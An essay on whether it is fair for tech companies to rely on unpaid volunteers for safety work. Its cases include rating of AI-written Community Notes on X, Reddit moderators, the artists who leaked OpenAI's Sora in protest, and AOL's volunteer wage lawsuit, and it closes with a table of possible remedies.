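Rating is the clearest case of work that AI has increased. Between September 2025 and March 2026, volunteers rated AI notes about 1.72 million times. At R Street's estimate of 90 seconds per rating, that took 43,100 hours, including about 6,900 spent rating notes as unnecessary. A note needs roughly ten ratings to appear, and in June 2026 more than half of the undecided notes had fewer. Miller and colleagues call raters' attention a finite resource, and X's deletion system exists largely to conserve it.

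R Street proposes AI raters as a solution. Several models, trained to imitate people with different politics, would assess notes first, and their votes would count for less than human ones. This would speed up rating, but it would also change the meaning of a displayed note, which at present is that people who usually disagree accepted it. A model's prediction that they would agree is useful for sorting the queue, but less persuasive to someone who distrusts X or its AI.

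There is some evidence that this distrust matters. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Grok's public answers were also less reliable than professional fact-checks. In a sample of 100 posts, they matched a human fact-checker's verdict 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time.

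Raters may become harder to keep if AI writes most of the notes. The main reward for rating well is the right to write notes, and that right matters less to volunteers who expect an AI to write them first. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters will find it satisfying when more of the notes they approve appear, which could keep them involved. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either yet.

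AI notes also depend heavily on reporters who have already investigated the claim. They cite Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human notes do. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good published sources are plentiful, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker think people are better at new situations, niche subjects and anything that requires cultural knowledge. A volunteer who was at the protest in Boston, for example, could have recognised the video without waiting for a news report.

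### Outside Community Notes

Other volunteers divide work with automated tools in a similar way. curl's maintainers still have to assess the flaws that AI tools find, and Reddit's moderators still have to correct their bots' mistakes.

Gray Swan's first red-teaming contest reversed these roles, with people devising the attacks and an AI system judging most of them. The AI system could do this because the organisers had defined success in advance. It is much harder to define in advance whether a correction is fair to both sides of an argument, so X still has to ask people.

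## Is it fair to depend on unpaid people?

Depending on unpaid people seems fair when they can stop without losing much and the company couldn't easily have fixed the problem itself. Hobbyists who attack a chatbot for fun usually meet both conditions, but victims who have to search for deepfakes of themselves usually don't.

### Exploitation by agreement

Critics of unpaid safety work mostly rely on some version of this argument:

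1. The company profits from work that it would otherwise have to buy.
2. The volunteers agreed to the terms, but agreement alone doesn't make terms fair.
3. The company keeps an unfairly large share of what the work is worth.
4. It therefore takes unfair advantage of the volunteers, even if they are glad to help.

Only some companies would have to pay for this work if their volunteers left. Reddit would need a lot of paid moderation. Williams and Miceli also argue that users who rate AI output save companies millions by doing checks that paid workers would otherwise do, though they give no calculation. But a developer that lost its public red-teamers might test less. In that case, the volunteers provided extra testing but didn't save the company any wages.

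A deal can be unfair even when both sides agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She agrees to the price and is better off, yet the seller seems to take unfair advantage of her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer used such cases to argue that exploitation can benefit both sides. On this view, a deal should be compared with a fair deal rather than with no deal. Likewise, a moderator who enjoys running a forum could benefit from the work and still get less than she should.

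Few moderators are as desperate as the hiker. Techdirt's *Exploiting Volunteers Online* argued that volunteers at the internet provider AOL knew the work was unpaid and could have stopped. That is a good argument about someone who spends 50 minutes at a red-teaming event, but a weaker one about a moderator who has spent ten years building a forum, because she can't take its members with her if she leaves.

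The hardest step is showing that the company's share is unfair, because that requires a standard for a fair share. An equal split of the gain is one candidate. In an example from the encyclopedia, a worker who needs $2 an hour to live on produces $10 of value and gets $3, so the employer takes $7 of the $8 gain, which looks unfair. But an equal split gives an odd result for the hiker. Her life is presumably worth far more to her than $1,000 is to the seller, so she gets most of the gain, yet she still seems to be the one wronged.

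Wertheimer preferred to ask what price a competitive market would have produced. For moderation, that could be $20 an hour, the median that American freelancers charge for similar work. But the market price for the volunteer role may be close to zero, because enough people want it that Reddit could replace protesting moderators with other volunteers. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, doubts this approach and argues that unfairness can't be what makes such deals wrong, although most philosophers think it is.

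*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that a price of zero is fair. It argues that technology companies treat users' data as capital the companies created, when it is partly the users' labour. A few huge companies can keep the price of this data low because they acquire most of it. In a Brookings piece with the same title, the team adds that most people would lose out if they withheld their data alone, and proposes "data labor unions" that could bargain over payment and call strikes. The proposal covers all user data, of which safety work is a tiny part, but the point about bargaining fits moderators well. One resignation would hardly affect Reddit, but the site crashed briefly when thousands of forums closed.

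Jonker (2024) argues in *Is Data Labor?* that producing data mostly isn't work in the everyday sense, because people expect work to take effort and to matter in their lives. But users have the same weak bargaining position as workers, and much of labour law exists to correct that weakness. Moderating a forum or checking security reports is also work in the everyday sense, so it has a better claim to protection than most of the data production in this debate.

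*Free Labor* (Terranova, 2003), which much of the later criticism builds on, is more ambivalent than its reputation suggests. Terranova calls unpaid online work "enjoyed and exploited" at the same time, but also writes that it is "not necessarily exploited labor". In the early online communities, people helped each other for the pleasure of it. Her concern is how businesses channel such work into revenue. A moderator's position could therefore change even if the work stayed the same, for example when Reddit began licensing posts to AI developers.

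Terranova also noticed that writing an operating system for free got more attention than hosting chats for free, which she attributed to a masculine idea of labour. That idea may still influence what companies pay for. Several offer five-figure bounties for finding flaws in code, while volunteer moderators are not paid for calming arguments.

### Who carries the cost

Another objection is that when a platform waits for reports, most of the work falls to the targets of abuse, because they have the strongest reason to report it. The work is also likely to distress them more than anyone else. Gillespie and colleagues raise the same concern about companies, which may rely unfairly on their own minority employees to test models for bias.

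This objection is strongest for deepfake victims, and paying them wouldn't resolve it. A woman paid $20 an hour to look for fake nudes of herself would still have to look at them. The objection is much weaker for bounty hunters and maintainers, who mostly deal with faults that don't target them personally.

Critics also argue that free help lets companies put off making their products safer. A company has less reason to prevent a harm if other people deal with the consequences for free. In the Grok case, for example, restricting one feature achieved far more than volunteers could have by reporting images one by one.

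But volunteers probably did not cause the delay. The 2024 audit of X's reporting forms suggests that the company responds mainly to legal pressure, and if nobody had complained about Grok, it would have had even less reason to act. The argument is stronger for curl, whose commercial users bought no new support contracts even when its maintainers stopped handling vulnerability reports for a month.

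### The civic case for volunteering

People choose most of this work, and many value it. According to Li and colleagues, Reddit's moderators appreciate their independence and the freedom to shape a community to suit its members. Commercial moderators have to follow a platform's guidelines, so a volunteer who became a paid moderator might gain $20 an hour but lose some of that independence.

Calling such arrangements exploitative also raises a puzzle. Reddit would wrong nobody by never opening a forum, so it is hard to see how it does something worse by opening one and letting volunteers run it on terms that both sides prefer to having no forum.

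In *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (2019), J. Nathan Matias studied Reddit moderators, including their 2015 protest, and found that their work had several meanings at once. It was unpaid labour that supported a business in their dealings with the company, and a form of public service to forum members. Among moderators, it was a position of power that depended partly on the approval of the others.

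On Matias's account, Reddit could still owe its moderators something. Many people serve on local committees without pay, but they normally have some say in how the place is run and can vote out those in charge, whereas Reddit's moderators can't vote out its executives. So if moderation is civic work, the natural complaint is about power more than wages. Gillespie and colleagues apply Matias's phrase to the "thumbs down" button on ChatGPT, which they call "opaque slivers" of civic labour because it isn't clear how the feedback reaches the designers. Users also get no reply, which makes it hard for them to feel they have a say in the system.

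A company can stop paying a critic whose findings it dislikes, which is another argument for leaving critics unpaid. But then only people who can afford to work for free can be critics. An income that the company doesn't control protects a critic's independence, and a grant or a university salary can provide one as well as a day job can.

### Does payment spoil the motive?

Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where payment weakens people's own reasons for doing something. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the idea in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) with Israeli school pupils who collected door to door for charity. Unpaid pupils collected about 239 shekels on average. Pupils whom the researchers promised a payment equal to 1% of what they collected raised about 154, and those promised 10% raised about 219.

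Evidence from blood donation suggests the opposite. In a 2013 review of field studies in *Science*, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported that 18 of 19 rewards had increased donations. Neither case is much like moderation, because the pupils were helping a charity and the donors were helping patients. Reddit moderators already know that a company makes money from their forums, so they may see an offer of pay more as an overdue share of that money than as an insult.

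Recognition without money can also keep volunteers contributing. Jana Gallus gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and this raised the share who kept editing by about 20%. Wikipedia belongs to a nonprofit, though, and volunteers might value a badge less if it came from a company worth billions.

Offering money can put off good volunteers, and it can also attract the wrong people. curl stopped paying for reports partly for this second reason, although the evidence is mixed on whether its bounty caused the flood of false reports. The risk is probably greatest where a report takes little work to produce and a lot of work to check. Paying a salary to an experienced moderator with a known record wouldn't have this problem.

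### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, gave the public access to it in protest. They belonged to a group of about 300 with free, unlimited use of the model. In the open letter *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of people were doing unpaid bug testing for a company worth $150 billion.

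The artists had joined as testers, red-teamers and "creative partners", but came to think that OpenAI mainly wanted them to make Sora look good. OpenAI had to approve each video before the artists could share it. A few of them would win screenings of their films through a competition, which they described in the letter as minimal compensation compared with the publicity OpenAI received. The signatories said they had nothing against AI as an artistic tool. They asked for fair compensation and encouraged artists to use open-source video models.

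Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, reports that people made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI cut off access. The company suspended access for all the testers, including any who were content with the arrangement. Fewer than 20 people signed the letter by name, and an unknown number of testers signed anonymously, so it is unclear how many of the 300 testers agreed with it.

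OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). The company said it was excited to offer the artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that OpenAI asked testers only to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

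This answers a charge of coercion, which wasn't really the artists' complaint. It doesn't explain why testers needed approval to share their work, a rule that makes a programme look more like advertising than criticism. The spokesperson also said artists had helped OpenAI prioritise features and safeguards, which supports the letter's claim that they were doing useful development work.

Boucher (2024), in *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, was only mildly sympathetic to the artists. He wondered how they could have misunderstood an agreement they had presumably signed, since software companies routinely use early access for publicity. He still wanted companies to pay artists and listen to them. His view seems about right, since the artists weren't tricked out of wages, but OpenAI could easily have paid them and let them show bad results as well as good ones.

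### Wage law and the AOL volunteers

In the 1990s, AOL rewarded volunteers with free access for monitoring its chat rooms and answering subscribers' questions. This reward was valuable while AOL's charges were high, but PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* reports that some volunteers began to complain as the charges fell.

Two former AOL volunteers, Brian Williams and Kelly Hallisey, sued the company in May 1999 on behalf of an estimated 10,000 people. Their lawyer argued that federal law doesn't let people donate their work to a business. "AOL isn't a charity," he told Internet News in *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages* (1999). He thought the company might owe as much as $20 million in back wages.

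The Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage, defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", as Texas A&M AgriLife's *Volunteer or Employee* explains. A company can therefore become an employer just by letting someone work. The U.S. Department of Labor makes an exception for people who volunteer for nonprofits, usually part-time, for public service, religious or humanitarian purposes. Ward and Smith's *Fair Labor Standards Act* quotes the department's rule for businesses: "employees may not volunteer services to for-profit private sector employers."

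The rule covers only employees, so it doesn't necessarily ban volunteer moderation on Reddit. Someone can do things that benefit a company without being its employee. Courts look at the whole relationship, including what the person expected in return and how much the company controlled the work. The volunteer's own opinion doesn't settle the question. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that people who worked in the Alamo Foundation's businesses for food and lodging were employees, even though they insisted they were volunteers.

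AOL was easy to challenge because it had treated some of its volunteers much like staff, with training, scheduled shifts and reports to file. The Labor Department stayed out of the dispute, and AOL eventually settled for $15 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AOL Settled with Unpaid "Volunteers" for $15 Million* (2011). Spread evenly over 10,000 people, that would be $1,500 each before legal fees. Terranova cites a report that volunteers were helping AOL bring in at least $7 million a month in 1996, so the settlement equaled about two months of that income.

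Because the case was settled, it set no precedent, and the courts never decided whether the volunteers were employees. A federal judge did rule on a claim by unpaid writers for The Huffington Post, who sought $105 million after AOL bought the site for $315 million. The judge decided that they had no right to a share, as Courthouse News' *Huffington Post Bloggers Cannot Cash In on Profits* reports. The writers weren't claiming the minimum wage, and they had known from the start that the site offered exposure instead of money.

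British law has a similar effect for a different reason. Its minimum-wage exemption for "voluntary workers" covers charities, voluntary organisations and some public bodies, but not ordinary companies. However, only a "worker" can claim the minimum wage, and being one normally requires a contract to do the work personally. A moderator who can stop at any time and expects nothing in return probably has no such contract.

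A small payment could turn a volunteer into a worker under British law. In 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that Martin Groom, a volunteer coastguard, was a worker during activities for which he could claim payment, although the agency that ran the service called the role voluntary. A platform that gave British moderators a few pounds per shift might therefore owe them the full minimum wage. This ruling and Gneezy and Rustichini's result suggest that a token payment may be the worst choice for both sides.

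### Why platforms keep moderators at a distance

Copyright law gives American companies another reason not to supervise volunteers closely, as *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* made clear. LiveJournal, a blogging site, hosted a popular celebrity-gossip forum, "Oh No They Didn't!", where volunteer moderators under a paid leader decided which user posts to publish. Mavrix, a photo agency, sued when its pictures appeared there.

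LiveJournal relied on the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that protects companies from damages for material they store "at the direction of a user". A lower court accepted this defense, but in 2017 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent the case back. It held that the moderators might legally be LiveJournal's agents, depending on how much control the company had over them. If they were, their decisions to publish could count as LiveJournal's own, and the company could lose its protection.

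The court didn't decide that the moderators were agents, and the ruling concerns only copyright. Another American law, Section 230, protects platforms from most other claims over users' posts, even if the platforms moderate those posts. A forum where moderators remove bad posts after publication also runs less risk than one where they approve every post beforehand.

Still, companies have a perverse incentive to give volunteers less support. Training, clear instructions and a paid supervisor would help many volunteers, but a lawyer could use them as evidence that the company controls the volunteers. Reddit told California that its moderators do most of their work without the company's involvement, which is probably accurate but also legally convenient. A legislature could reduce the problem by stating that a company doesn't become an employer, or lose its copyright protection, merely by training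 or counselling volunteers.

### What would make it fairer

| Remedy | What it improves | Cost or weakness | Where someone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Income, and access for people who can't afford to work free | A wage bill, and more control by the company | Contract moderators; curl's developers with income from support contracts |
| Prizes | Rewards for skilled finders | Most entrants earn nothing | Gray Swan's contests; bug bounties |
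| Shares | A stake in the company's growth | Buyers need savings and may lose money | Reddit's 2024 flotation |
| Grants to independent groups | Income without an employer's control | The funder can withdraw | Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, for open-source projects including curl |
| Credit | Recognition, and sometimes a career | Doesn't pay the rent | Awards on German-language Wikipedia |
| Data access | Outsiders can check the company's claims | Risks to privacy, and help for manipulators | Community Notes on X |
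| Mental-health support | Some of the distress | People may not ask for it | On-call therapists at DEF CON in 2023 |
| A say in the rules | The lack of power | Slower decisions, and the most active may dominate | Stack Exchange's settlement with its moderators |
| A minimum of paid staff | Cover for urgent or distressing cases | A wage bill | TikTok, which chose to keep its professional fact-checkers |

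Reddit's offer of shares was less generous than it may sound. When the company went public in March 2024, it reserved up to 8% of the shares on sale for a group that included selected users and moderators, along with friends and relatives of some employees. They had to pay $34 a share, the same as other investors. The price closed at $50.44 on the first day, so someone who bought 100 shares for $3,400 had an unrealized gain of $1,644. Moderators who couldn't afford shares got nothing, and neither did those outside the United States, who weren't eligible. Owning a few shares also gave moderators no real influence over how Reddit treats them.

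Li and colleagues suggest that moderators could instead demand as many hours of software engineering for better tools as they volunteer. Based on the 2020 estimate of their hours, that would mean about 85 full-time engineers. At $200,000 each, they would cost Reddit $17 million, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. This is probably better for moderators than wages. Dividing the $3.4 million their work is worth among the 21,522 active moderators would give them an average of only $158 a year, while better tools could save all of them time.

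Another of their proposals is a "volunteer-dependence" tax on companies, based on the market value of the free work they receive. Independent "labor auditors" could measure the hours from volunteers' logs. The tax would make the subsidy visible, but even at 100% of the 2020 estimate it would cost Reddit only $3.4 million a year, too little to change how the company behaves. It might also tempt companies to discourage volunteering that forum members want.

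Giving volunteers a say in the rules answers the civic complaint most directly, but somebody has to decide who speaks for them. Li and colleagues warn that a few very active moderators could dominate any negotiation. A vote would be excessive for people who merely rate a chatbot's answers. They would be better served by Williams and Miceli's proposal that companies explain how they use the feedback, let people opt out, and give them a chance to seek fair pay.

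Volunteers who deal with disturbing material may need one another as well as counselling. Gillespie and colleagues cite research that found support from others in the same role is essential for content moderators. Informal communities of red-teamers already exist online. A company could help them at little cost by letting testers discuss what they have seen, which a strict confidentiality agreement may prevent.

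These payments and privileges would do little for a deepfake victim, who needs the platform to find existing copies and stop new ones. That takes paid staff and changes to the product. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many content moderators they have for each official EU language, but it doesn't set a minimum.
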